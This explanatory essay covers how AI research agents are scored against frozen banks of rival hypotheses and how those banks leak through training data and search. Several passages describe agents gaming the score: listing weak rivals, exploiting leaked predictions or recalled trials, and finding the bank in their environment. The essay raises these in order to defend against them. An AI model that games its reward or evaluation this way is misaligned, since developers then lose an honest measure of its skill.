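# How research agents come to know the frozen bank of rival hypotheses meant to test them

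## What a frozen bank of rival hypotheses is and how it scores a research agent

A research agent is an AI system that proposes scientific hypotheses and designs or runs experiments, usually with tools such as a code interpreter, a simulator or a search engine for papers. Most current research agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. These agents can produce hypotheses much faster than people can check them, so it is important that their experiments actually test those hypotheses.

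A rival hypothesis is an alternative explanation of the same observations that an experiment should be able to rule out. An experiment tests a hypothesis only if a rival predicts a different result, and an experiment whose result the rivals predict differently is called a discriminating experiment. Suppose there are competing explanations for peptic ulcers, which are open sores in the lining of the stomach or upper gut. Measuring patients' stomach acid settles little if every explanation allows for acid. Treating patients with antibiotics is more useful, because the infection hypothesis predicts that the ulcers will stay away afterwards and the stress hypothesis does not.

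A developer can reward a research agent for designing experiments that distinguish between rival hypotheses. To compute the reward, a program scores the agent's experiments against a bank, which is a stored list of rival hypotheses and their predictions. The bank is frozen if the developer fixes it before training or testing the agent and nothing the agent does can change it.

The idea of testing rival hypotheses is much older than AI. Chamberlin (1965), in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, a geologist's lecture that first appeared in 1890, described how a scientist who offers an explanation soon feels a parent's affection for it, looks for facts that support it and presses the other facts to fit. Chamberlin's remedy was to consider every tenable explanation and become the parent of them all, adopting those the scientist did not author. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, made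 this a routine: devise alternative hypotheses, devise a crucial experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude one or more of them, carry it out cleanly, and repeat with whatever remains. Platt credited this habit for the speed of molecular biology and high-energy physics. Platt has been severely criticized for idealizing those fields and for weak history of science, as the later article *Strong Inference: Rationale or Inspiration?* notes, but the logic of exclusion does not depend on that history.

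### Why the rivals come from outside the agent

In the simplest arrangement, the agent generates its own rival hypotheses. In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), a smaller language model generates batches of candidate hypotheses, a larger one turns them into a main hypothesis with alternatives, and the system picks experiments for which the candidates predict different results. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) instructs a lone agent to attack its own hypothesis with "the strongest alternative you can construct", so the strength of that alternative depends entirely on the agent.

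This matters more once the score is used as a reward. If the score measures how well an experiment separates the listed hypotheses, an agent that also writes the list can raise its score in two ways. It can design a better experiment or, more easily, list rivals that almost any experiment would rule out.

However, an agent can produce weak rivals without gaming its score. According to *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), a single agent tends to confirm its own hypotheses because the model that proposed an idea has no structural incentive to disconfirm it. The paper's remedy is a panel of three agents, one of them a designated contrarian. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes a generated hypothesis too simple to support any conclusion, a flaw the models missed even when they reviewed their own work. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that an agent often cannot identify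 the design that would separate its hypothesis from rivals until someone has supplied much of that design. A contrarian panel may help with the missing incentive, but whether it helps with the missing ability is less clear, since agents that run on the same model are likely to miss the same things.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues for separating the generation of hypotheses from their acceptance, with independent modules that identify decisive experiments and reject candidates that no observation could distinguish. One way to get that independence is to take the rival hypotheses from published papers. Some scientist thought each one worth defending or testing in print, so their strength does not depend on the agent. If the list could change in response to what the agent proposed, nobody could tell whether a rising score reflected better experiments or weaker rivals. Freezing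 the list ensures that different agents, or the same agent at different times, are tested against the same rivals.

There is some experimental support for an outside list, but it comes from a game, Twenty Questions. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, trained a language model to ask informative questions, and the same model supplied both the possible answers and the probabilities used to compute its reward. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, took both from outside the model and held them fixed. Their model did better on most categories than one trained by the earlier method, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the outside list, because they also trained the reasoning that the model writes before each question.

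The drawback is plain enough. A rival that comes from a published paper is a rival that the agent may already have met.

### What one entry holds

A bank entry needs a statement of the hypothesis, its predictions and the paper it came from. Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, offer a good model of the format, although they built it for another purpose. Their system, Theorizer, synthesized 2,856 theories from 13,744 papers. Each theory consists of one or more laws, and each law has a scope (the conditions under which it should hold, with known exceptions) and the evidence for it. To check the laws against later papers, a language model writes out each law's predictions. Each prediction comes with the measurements that would bear on it, the comparison a study must report to count as a test, and explicit criteria for support and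 contradiction.

In the ulcer bank, the entry for infection might state that bacteria in the stomach lining cause peptic ulcers. Its scope would be patients who carry the bacteria, and its prediction would be that ulcers seldom return after antibiotics clear the infection. The test requirement would be a comparison group that received no antibiotics, and the source would be the paper that proposed the idea. The bank may also store a verdict, the rival hypothesis that later evidence supported, which in this example is infection.

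Such entries have to be checked before the bank is frozen, because freezing preserves any errors. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract claims about mechanisms from papers in 14 scientific fields, and people then checked the claims against the papers. A later review by ten people with scientific backgrounds still led the team to rebuild 17 of the mechanisms because they lacked scientific coherence.

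A second difficulty is that papers usually predict a direction ("relapse will be rarer"), while the score needs a probability. An agent may also propose an experiment for which no paper gives a prediction. Kriz and colleagues faced the same problem with free-form questions, which cannot be listed in advance. They had a separate, larger language model estimate the probability of each answer under each hypothesis. A bank that scores open-ended experiments needs similar estimates, and its scores will be only as accurate as they are.

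### Expected information gain

The usual score is expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956. It is the average amount, in bits, by which an experiment would reduce uncertainty over the listed hypotheses. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which each hypothesis either fits a result or does not. The gain from a test is then the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the number of hypotheses remaining before the test to the number remaining after it, so halving the number of hypotheses, say from eight to four, yields one bit.

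Most scientific hypotheses only make results more or less likely, so the general formula works with probabilities. For an experiment x with possible outcomes y, and a finite list of hypotheses h₁ to hₙ with prior probabilities p(hᵢ),

EIG(x) = H[p(y | x)] − Σᵢ p(hᵢ) · H[p(y | hᵢ, x)]

where p(y | x) = Σᵢ p(hᵢ) · p(y | hᵢ, x) is the chance of each outcome averaged over the list, and H is Shannon entropy, the sum of −p · log₂ p over the outcomes. With equal priors, every p(hᵢ) is 1/n. The first term is the uncertainty about the result before anyone knows which hypothesis is true. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if one did know. The difference also equals the expected drop in uncertainty about the hypotheses themselves, which is the quantity of interest.

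Suppose the ulcer bank now holds three equally likely rivals: excess acid, stress and infection. The agent proposes to give patients antibiotics and record whether each patient's ulcer returns. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

| Rival hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of relapse after antibiotics | Probability if the ulcer returns | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
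| Excess acid | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Stress | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Infection | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.69 |

Averaged over the three rivals, the chance that one patient relapses is about 0.57, which gives the outcome an entropy of 0.987 bits. If the cause were known, the remaining entropy would be 0.722 bits under acid, 0.722 under stress and 0.469 under infection, or 0.638 on average. The experiment therefore scores 0.987 − 0.638, or about 0.35 bits. Identifying the cause outright would score log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Acid and stress make the same prediction, so this experiment can't separate them, and even a perfect test for infection would score only 0.92 bits.

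Freezing the bank stops the agent from raising its score by rewriting the rival hypotheses. In the same example, if the agent could make the acid and stress hypotheses each predict certain relapse, a cruder claim than any careful advocate would make, the score for the same experiment would rise from 0.35 to about 0.72 bits. Nobody would have learned anything more about ulcers.

A good experiment can score low if it tests a hypothesis that the frozen bank omits. Suppose anti-inflammatory painkillers cause some ulcers, but the bank has no entry for them. An agent proposes that half of a group of daily users stop taking the drugs, to see whether their ulcers heal faster than those of the other half. Acid, stress and infection all give the same low chance of a difference, say 0.05. The averaged prediction then equals each individual prediction, the two terms of the formula cancel, and the experiment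 earns 0 bits. If the designer added painkillers as a fourth, equally likely entry that gave a 0.8 chance of a difference, the same experiment would earn about 0.40 bits. Kriz and colleagues saw this effect when the question "Is it a mammal?" earned almost no credit against a list of only mammals. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the experiment is poor or the bank is missing a relevant hypothesis.

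The formula also assumes that exactly one listed hypothesis is true. Chamberlin's own example doesn't fit this assumption, because he argued that river valleys, glaciers and the sagging of the earth's crust all helped form the basins of the Great Lakes. Where causes combine, the bank needs entries for the combinations, or the score will reward the agent for picking one explanation when several are partly right.

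A designer can also score an experiment by its actual result instead of its expected gain. If infection is the true cause and the ulcer stays away, the realized gain is about 1.05 bits. In the one case in ten where the ulcer returns, the result is evidence against the true cause, and the realized gain is about −2.50 bits. Expected gain doesn't depend on this luck, and Kriz and colleagues found it the better training signal in three of their four categories. It also doesn't use the verdict, while realized gain and a score for naming the right cause both do.

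### Current systems that set hypotheses against each other

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that tests rival theories against each other with very little human involvement, from designing experiments to revising the theories. It studies how people choose between two products rated by experts of differing reliability. The researchers supply two seed theories from the psychological literature. One might be that people follow the most reliable expert who rates the two products differently, and the other that they add up all the ratings, weighted by reliability. A language-model agent designs an experiment for which the two theories predict different choices, the system collects choices from people online, another agent judges how the theories fared, and a third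 revises or replaces the weaker one. Over five cycles and 250 participants, the best theory's error in predicting people's choices fell from 0.093 to 0.0097.

AutoCog takes its first rivals from the literature but does not freeze them, since it rewrites the loser in every cycle. This suits a search for better theories but would make the rivals a poor measure of the agent.

Jagadish and colleagues also tested how much familiarity with the literature helped AutoCog, since language models' training data includes the established theories of decision-making. On simulated choices, AutoCog recovered three textbook strategies with an average error of 0.013 when there was no noise. Two unusual strategies, relying on a single cue and choosing against the majority, had much larger errors, 0.14 and 0.21, and needed up to twenty cycles instead of five. Jagadish and colleagues attribute this to a bias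 toward familiar theories, which more cycles can overcome. But familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, because AutoCog recovered other unconventional strategies, such as alternating between the options, about as accurately as the textbook ones.

Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, come closer to a frozen bank. Their list of 20 candidate mechanisms for catalytic reactions comes from a 2023 chemistry paper. Each of 200 simulated reactions follows one of these mechanisms, and the agent has up to five experiments to identify it. For each experiment, the agent chooses the starting concentrations, and the simulator returns noisy measurements along with how well each of the 20 candidates fits them. The agent is scored on how often the true mechanism fits best and on how much uncertainty, measured as entropy, remains over the list. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of ten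 language models, beat two standard methods for choosing experiments but did not match a reference program that could simulate every mechanism and pick the experiment with the highest approximate information gain. The weaker models could often identify the plausible mechanisms and explain how they differed, but they were less reliable at using this to design a suitable experiment. Knowing the list is part of the task, since the agent can see all 20 mechanisms and only the identity of the one that produced the data is hidden.

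Xie and colleagues do fix their mechanisms in advance and hide them, but they score the hypotheses an agent writes about existing data, not experiments it designs. None of these three systems scores an agent's experiments against published rival hypotheses that the agent is not supposed to have seen, so evidence on how such a bank would leak has to come largely from other kinds of AI test.

### Where an agent's information comes from

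Leakage occurs when information about the bank reaches the agent and lets it score well without the skill the bank is meant to test. The same problem in ordinary AI tests is called benchmark contamination, in which test items or their answers reach the model.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts a model's internal weights so that it better predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, including scientific papers. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behavior more likely. Kriz and colleagues used expected information gain as that reward.

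The agent also receives information during a run. The prompt context is the text the model is given, including its instructions, any documents the developer supplies and the results so far. AutoCog, for instance, puts the relevant theories and data there at each stage. A retrieval tool is a program the agent can call to search for documents and add them to its context. Theorizer used one to gather up to 100 papers for each question.

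A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The model behind Theorizer had a reported cutoff of June 2024, but Jansen and colleagues also gave it papers from the following twelve months through the retrieval tool, so they had to test its theories on papers from July 2025 onward.

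## What can leak, and when knowing it spoils the score

An agent may know only some parts of a bank: the rival hypotheses, which of them the designer included, the predictions stored with them, the published experiment that separated them, or the verdict. What the agent can do depends on which parts it knows. If it knows the rivals, it must still design an experiment to separate them, unless it also remembers the published one and can propose it again.

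### Five things an agent may know

Any agent trained on medical papers will know that doctors have blamed ulcers on excess acid, stress and infection. It still has to find an experiment that can tell these explanations apart, and proposing to measure stomach acid would score nothing. The score therefore measures experimental design, although it can't show that the agent could have thought of the rival hypotheses unaided.

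An agent can't learn which rivals are in the bank by studying ulcers, because that information isn't in any paper. An agent that doesn't know the example bank omits painkillers may propose the painkiller trial and score 0 bits. An agent that has seen the bank will drop that trial, propose an antibiotic trial and score 0.35 bits. The second agent scores higher because it knows what the designer left out, and that knowledge leads it away from an explanation that deserves a test.

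The stored predictions are the probabilities in the formula for expected information gain. An agent that has them can compute the score of any experiment the bank covers and pick the highest-scoring one. It no longer has to work out what stress or infection implies for a given treatment, which is much of the work of designing an experiment. It can also exploit the designer's mistakes. Suppose every rival really gives a 0.5 chance that a patient's stomach acid is high, but the bank records 0.05 for stress. Measuring acid would then score 0.17 bits instead of 0, and an agent with access to the stored numbers could find the error and exploit it. *EvoBelief* (2026), a design for self-improving agents, judges each rival by a prediction frozen before the test. Freezing keeps anyone from adjusting the prediction to fit the result, but it doesn't stop the prediction from leaking to the agent.

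An agent may also remember the experiment. Published trials have already given ulcer patients antibiotics and counted the relapses. If the agent proposes antibiotics because it remembers those trials, it earns 0.35 bits, the same as an agent that worked out the idea from the three hypotheses. The score for this question therefore no longer measures how well an agent designs experiments.

The value of knowing the verdict depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a second experiment would relieve patients' stress and record whether their ulcers return, with a relapse chance of 0.1 under the stress hypothesis and 0.8 under acid and infection. These are the antibiotic trial's numbers with stress and infection swapped, so the expected gain is again 0.35 bits, and an agent scored on expected gain has no reason to prefer either trial. If the designer scores actual results instead, the antibiotic trial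 will yield 0.70 bits on average and the stress trial only 0.17, because infection is the true cause. An agent that knows the verdict picks the antibiotic trial and scores four times as high with a design that is no better. If the designer scores agents on naming the right cause, that agent doesn't need an experiment at all.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses a coarser scale than this for leaks to agents that search the web during a test. It distinguishes pages that reveal only a benchmark's name or question numbers, pages that give a question's context, such as the article behind it, and pages that give the question with its answer. For a bank, the article behind an entry can reveal nearly as much as the answer, because a single paper on ulcers, for example, may give the rival hypotheses, their predictions, the trial results and which hypothesis the results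 supported.

### The argument that a leak invalidates the reward

The case against a leaked bank has four premises.

1. The developer uses the reward to measure or train one skill, designing experiments that separate rival explanations.
2. The agent has information about the bank.
3. That information lets the agent earn a high score without using the skill.
4. A high score that needs no skill is no evidence of skill, and rewarding it trains whatever the agent did instead.

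If all four hold, the reward neither measures experimental design nor teaches it.

The opening premise is the developer's choice. If the developer also wants to measure how well the agent thinks of good hypotheses, even an agent that merely knows the rivals has skipped part of the task.

When the bank's entries come from the literature, it is hard to dispute that the agent has information about the bank. *Autonomous Research Agents* concludes that contamination affects tests of reproduction and discovery most, because their targets come from published papers that are very likely in the training data.

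*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) illustrates the last premise with two students who both score 92% on an exam. One reasoned through the questions and the other had the answer key, but the scores alone don't show which is which. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse than in an exam, because rewarding an agent for recalling a trial makes it recall trials more readily.

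The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise, that the information lets the agent bypass the skill. Writers on ordinary benchmarks often skip this premise. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) move almost directly from finding test questions in training data to concluding that scores often reflect recall. This is reasonable when a question has a single stored answer, because a model that has memorized the answer can repeat it. Most of what leaks from a bank of rival hypotheses isn't an answer, so the premise needs a separate defense for each leak.

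*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) defines leakage as any flaw in the test data that lets a model cheat with information it should not have. To apply this definition, someone still has to decide what a research agent should and shouldn't know.

### Three agents and one bank

Three hypothetical agents face the ulcer bank. The reader has read every paper on ulcers but has never seen the list of rivals. The list-holder knows the names of the three rivals but not their predictions. The recaller remembers the antibiotic trial that settled the question.

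Suppose the reader's papers stop before the antibiotic trials. The reader then knows a lot about what is in the bank, but none of it amounts to an experiment, so the argument fails at the third premise. The reader still has to design an experiment, and the score measures how well it does that. The score may even be too low, because the reader knows about painkillers and might devote an experiment to them.

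If the reader's papers extended a few years later, they would include the trials, and the reader would become the recaller. This is awkward for anyone who builds a bank from settled questions, because an agent given every paper also gets the one with the answer.

For the list-holder, the third premise is partly true. The list saves it from proposing experiments on unlisted rivals, so its score will look better than the reader's even if the reader designs better experiments. But the list-holder still has to design an experiment that separates acid from infection. If every agent in a comparison holds the same list, none gains an advantage, and their scores still rank them by design skill. The scores mislead when they are used to compare agents that have the list with agents that don't, or to predict how a list-holder would do on a question with no list.

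The recaller meets all four premises. Its 0.35 bits don't show whether it can design an experiment. A person who remembers a famous trial often understands why it worked, and the same could be true of an agent. To find out, a developer could change the problem, for instance by asking how to test the infection hypothesis in patients who cannot take antibiotics. The published trial would no longer fit, so the agent would have to design something else.

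### The open-book objection

The most serious objection is that a good scientist should know the rival hypotheses, as Chamberlin and Platt both urged. A specialist who had never heard of the infection hypothesis would design worse ulcer experiments. On this view, a test that works only on ignorant agents rewards the wrong thing. It is also unrealistic, because a research agent in use will have both its training and a search tool.

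Angulo and colleagues accept most of this, but argue that prior access is contamination only when it lets the system reach the score by some means other than the ability the score is supposed to measure. On this view, the reader's knowledge of acid, stress and infection is ordinary preparation, while the recaller's memory of the trial is contamination if the score is supposed to measure design ability. This doesn't settle every case, because someone still has to find out whether a given piece of knowledge provides such a means. Some recent experiments bear on that question.

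In the catalysis test by Kuroki and colleagues, agents can see the list of mechanisms. Of the ten models tested, three beat both standard methods for choosing experiments and one, Qwen3-32B, fell below both. If knowing the list made the task easy, the models should have scored about the same. Two agents' reasoning on the same reaction shows how scores can differ. Both had narrowed the problem to the same few mechanisms. One proposed running the reaction short of starting material, because a mechanism that needs an extra molecule of that material would then slow or stall while its rivals kept going. The other added some of the finished product, which had little to do with the difference it had just described. Across the ten models, ratings of experimental design correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.92), but language models gave those ratings, and one of the two chemists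 who checked a sample agreed with them only moderately.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *SciGame*, where they gave agents the same simulated systems with and without candidate laws. Each system follows either a law from a scientific paper or an altered version of it, so an agent given both formulas only has to find out which one holds. On laws from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the test, solved more than 95% of tasks after one measurement when given both formulas. Without them, it solved almost none after one or two measurements, and only 30.6% of those with altered laws after eight. These figures count a task as solved if the agent's predictions were accurate enough, even if its formula was wrong.

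The two results are compatible because the candidates were harder to separate in one study than in the other. SciGame's simulator adds no noise and offers only two candidates, so many measurements will distinguish them and the agent hardly needs to design anything. Kuroki and colleagues used 20 similar mechanisms and noisy data. Showing the agent the list does little harm when the rivals are hard to tell apart, but it can make the test uninformative when they are few and crude.

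Knowing the verdict is harder to excuse as preparation, but a designer can make that knowledge not enough to pass. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) has 52 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. The agent receives what the laboratory knew at some point, requests experiments of its own design and submits a report, which a grader compares with what the laboratory found later. Most grading items check either whether the conclusion is correct or whether the agent reached it from evidence it obtained in that run. A report that misses full credit on any core item scores zero. Two models with no budget for experiments passed none of the tasks.

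Wan and Zhu also changed the hidden truth while keeping the agent's briefing word for word the same. An agent reciting the original paper would have given the old conclusion, but in 8 of 10 usable cases the agents' conclusions followed the new truth. However, there was little memory to overcome. When asked without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the source's conclusion for none of the 52 tasks. The experiments therefore show that these tasks are hard to solve by guessing, but they show less about how well the grading would work on an agent that did remember.

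Opus 5.5 often lacked the skill that a bank is meant to reward. In 7 of its 16 failed runs on tasks with experiments, it accepted a mechanism without testing it. In one task, a sugar measurement on oysters came out about 30% too low. The model checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but it never tested the one-microliter transfer, which was delivering only about 70% of the sample.

Memory matters much more with published formulas. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports an audit in which models saw only the names of the input and output variables and had to write the best published formula. Opus 5.5 reproduced 44.1% of them. It also reports tests on altered systems, whose true law contains something that the published formula lacks. Models recovered the published part in 92% of the tasks whose formulas were most widely recalled and in 61%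 of those least recalled. They recovered the full law in only 12% to 13% of cases, however well known the formula was. Well-known formulas may also be simpler, so recall need not explain the whole gap between 92% and 61%. Still, the results suggest that memory helps an agent recover what has been published but does little to help it find anything more. Recall is therefore a greater risk when a bank gives credit for the paper's own experiment than when it demands a different one.

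A designer can also measure what the agent already believed. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) test how models weigh biological evidence without showing them the experiment that decides each hypothesis. They ask the model for the probability that the hypothesis is true before showing any evidence, then again as results arrive, and measure each change in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). This separates the effect of a result from the model's initial belief. In the ulcer bank, an agent that put 0.95 on infection before its first experiment would have started with a verdict, but the designer couldn't tell from that number whether the agent had read the verdict or inferred it.

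### Five types of contamination and the remedies they defeat

Even with the general reply, a designer still needs to know which precautions work against which leaks. With that in mind, Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by whether the information arrives through training or during the test run. They divide what arrives through training by whether it concerns the test item itself, the evidence behind it, the event that later resolved it, or the general pattern it follows. Each type survives at least the usual remedy for the one before it.

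| Type | What it would be for the ulcer bank | What closes it | What fails to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The bank, or a paraphrase or translation of it, in the training data | Withholding the bank | |
| Derivative | The papers behind the entries | Tracking sources; entries that combine several papers | Withholding the bank |
| Temporal | Later trials that settled the question | Questions still open at the knowledge cutoff | Tracking the original sources |
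| Distributional | A familiar pattern: remove the suspected cause and count relapses | Altered or newly generated entries | Entries newer than the cutoff |
| Acquired | Any of this, found during the run | Isolation, a cleaned environment and a review of the agent's log | Every remedy applied to training |

Derivative contamination matters most for a bank drawn from papers. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private medical test written from published case reports. Even if nobody leaks the test, it is contaminated from the day its designers write it, because the reports are in the training data. The ulcer bank has the same problem, and keeping it secret cannot fix it. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing test questions only as the internal numbers that a model computes while reading them, so that a model can answer the questions but not learn from them. This would protect the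 bank's entries but not the papers behind them, which are already in print.

Writing entries that no single paper contains might work as a remedy. A designer could take the infection hypothesis from one paper and the effects of a drug from another, and build the discriminating experiment from both. However, the more the designer combines and adapts, the more the rivals' strength depends on the designer rather than the literature.

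Temporal contamination mainly leaks the verdict. A designer can prevent this by choosing questions that were still open at the model's cutoff, but an open question has no verdict to store. The designer then has to score expected information gain instead of rewarding the agent for naming the right cause.

It is debatable whether distributional contamination spoils a test of experimental design. Removing a suspected cause and comparing the results with an untreated group is a pattern, but it is also sound method that a developer may want the agent to have learned. Angulo and colleagues say it depends on what the score is meant to measure. They recommend choosing a set of alterations before scoring, such as new names or numbers, and reporting results on both the original and the altered items. In an altered ulcer bank, all three rivals might predict few relapses after antibiotics. An agent that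 only repeated the pattern would still propose antibiotics and score zero.

Unlike the other types, acquired contamination is specific to a run. The agent may find the bank in a file left in its environment, look it up on the web, or break out of the environment, so a designer can't certify in advance that a bank is safe from it. Angulo and colleagues want anyone who publishes a score to state the precautions taken in that run.

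Two of the ways a bank can leak don't fit the scheme well. If a developer pastes a list into the prompt, it counts as acquired because it arrives during the run, even though the agent did nothing to acquire it. If an agent infers the bank from its rewards, it learns about the items through training, which suggests direct contamination. But withholding the bank, the usual remedy, doesn't stop this leak, because the developer can't use the bank as a reward without letting it affect the agent.

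### What evaluators disclose

Angulo and colleagues also checked whether published evaluations report controls for each type of contamination. They collected 41 documents: 12 system cards (the reports that developers publish alongside new models), 20 benchmark papers and 9 reports by outside evaluators. Two coders who had not helped design the scheme read the documents independently, using a written manual. For the first capability score in each document, they recorded whether the text fully reported, partly reported or omitted a control for each type, along with three other facts about the test.

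Three documents dropped out, and none of the remaining 38 addressed all five types of contamination. Only 5% fully reported a control for direct contamination, the best-known type, while 8% did so for temporal contamination and 8% for distributional contamination. None fully reported a control for derivative contamination, although 11% at least touched on it. Of the 21 documents whose systems could access anything beyond their own weights, one fully reported a control for acquired contamination.

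The coders often disagreed. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the 29 documents in the main round, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight recorded facts, with a median of 0.21. When one coder repeated some of the work, kappa between the two attempts was 0.84, so one person's carelessness doesn't fully explain the disagreement between the coders. Many disputes about acquired contamination concerned whether the category applied to the test.

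The coders gave the same answer on derivative contamination for 79% of documents, almost always that the document contained nothing on the subject. Kappa is still low because it discounts agreement when nearly every answer is the same. The audit therefore can't show whether two people would agree about a document that did describe a control for derivative contamination. But its main finding, that no document fully reported on the subject, would hold even if every dispute had gone in the documents' favor.

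### How far the evidence from other tests applies

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how leaking a bank of rival hypotheses changes an agent's score. SciGame, by Zhao and colleagues, comes closest, because it runs the same tasks with and without the candidate hypotheses. However, it gives the agent the candidates openly, and it scores the law the agent finally submits, not the experiments that led to it.

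Research on ordinary benchmarks is a good guide to how the bank can leak. A paper enters the training data the same way whether someone later turns it into an exam question or a bank entry, and a search tool will find it just as easily. Remedies that fail for benchmarks should fail here for the same reasons, because hiding a test leaves its sources available.

A leaked bank may affect the score less than a leaked exam question does, because it may give away only the rivals, whereas an exam question usually gives away its one correct answer. The effect of exposure also varies among tests built from scientific papers. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published findings, compared tasks of equal difficulty from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff and found no strong sign of contamination. The cutoff dates were approximate and the groups small, so the comparison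 could have missed a moderate effect.

Benchmark studies also usually test a finished model, whereas a developer who uses a bank as a reward applies it repeatedly during training, each time strengthening whatever behavior earned the score. Scores from a single test can't show whether exploiting a leak worth a few points would grow into the agent's main strategy during training or give way to a better one.

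Researchers could study this directly by giving one agent the same set of questions several times, supplying only one of these each time: the rivals, the list, the predictions, the published experiment or the verdict. Scientists who had not seen the bank would judge the experiments the agent proposed. If supplying the list raised the agent's score but not the scientists' opinion of its experiments, the list would have given the agent a way to earn reward without designing better experiments.

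## Training on the papers the bank was drawn from

An agent that has never seen the ulcer bank can still learn most of its contents from ordinary scientific writing, through derivative contamination. A paper proposing that infection causes ulcers contains an entry's hypothesis, the rivals it argues against and the results it predicts. The report of an antibiotic trial contains the experiment and its outcome. A later review covers the explanations doctors once held and the one now accepted, while a textbook may give only the accepted one. Newspaper articles and online discussions repeat the conclusion in everyday language. A model trained on all of these could write most of the entry. It would lack only the designer's choices of which rivals to include and what probabilities to attach to their predictions.

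During pretraining, passages that make the same claim in different words tend to push the model's weights in similar directions. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which models remembered a fact only after training on many paraphrases of it. Scientific fields produce such paraphrases constantly. For example, many later papers on ulcers restate the infection hypothesis in their introductions.

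### Why deleting matching text leaves the facts

Developers usually try to delete test material from the training data before they train a model. They commonly do this by searching for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or word fragments) that appear in both the test and the training data. OpenAI counted a shared 13-gram as contamination for GPT-3, and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4.

Rewording test questions is enough to get them past the filter. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword test questions until the filter no longer matched them, then trained other models on the reworded versions. On GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score of Llama 2 13B (a model with 13 billion parameters, or adjustable weights) rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. On HumanEval, which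 tests programming in Python, CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0% to 81.1% after training on reworded Python solutions, and still reached 48.2% when the solutions were in C instead. The models were trained heavily on the reworded material, with 16 passes through the questions for a third test, MMLU, so the results show what a filter can miss rather than how much a typical training run would gain.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could complete passages deleted from their training data. They pretrained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected passages of 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) that a model could finish word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained new models from scratch. The new models still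 completed about 40% of the deleted passages. When Liu and colleagues also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. The models could still complete some passages because near copies remained in the data, and others because their endings were easy to predict, as in a counting sequence. The stricter filter nearly eliminated word-for-word completion, but an agent can know that antibiotics prevent relapse without being able to complete any particular sentence about it.

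Sentences that give away a test answer often have nothing to do with the test. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a search method for very large text collections that also finds near matches, flagged 36 examples of benchmark contamination that exact search had missed. In one, the matching text was an ordinary explanation of the difference between direct and alternating current. Filtering out every such sentence would remove much of the physics a model needs.

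*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such text is in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. The researchers searched 1% of the pretraining text and all the data from later training stages for semantic duplicates, meaning differently worded examples that would still teach a model to solve the test item. A language model judged the candidates, and the researchers checked its judgments against 190 pairs they had labeled by hand. Every programming exercise in the MBPP test had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the harder problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The researchers then reproduced the filters that several developers use. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates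 and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

To remove the infection hypothesis from the training data, a developer would have to delete every passage that conveys it, including most of the modern literature on ulcers. An agent trained on what was left would know too little about ulcers to be much use as a researcher.

### Measuring what a leak does to a score

Finding a test answer in the training data doesn't show that it changed the score, because the model might have answered correctly anyway. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured the change by controlling which answers a model saw. Each task is a short program with one value missing, together with a meaningless key and four candidate values. A private table links the key to the correct value, and nothing in the task reveals the link. A model that hasn't seen the table can only guess, so it should be right 25% of the time. Singh ran the program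 with all four values to make sure exactly one always gave the right output.

Singh wrote 2,048 task families, half involving database queries and half involving Python, and tested two models on them. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished model. One adapter was trained on the answers to half of the families and the other on the answers to the rest. Singh could therefore compare, on every task, an adapter that had been trained on the answer with one that had not.

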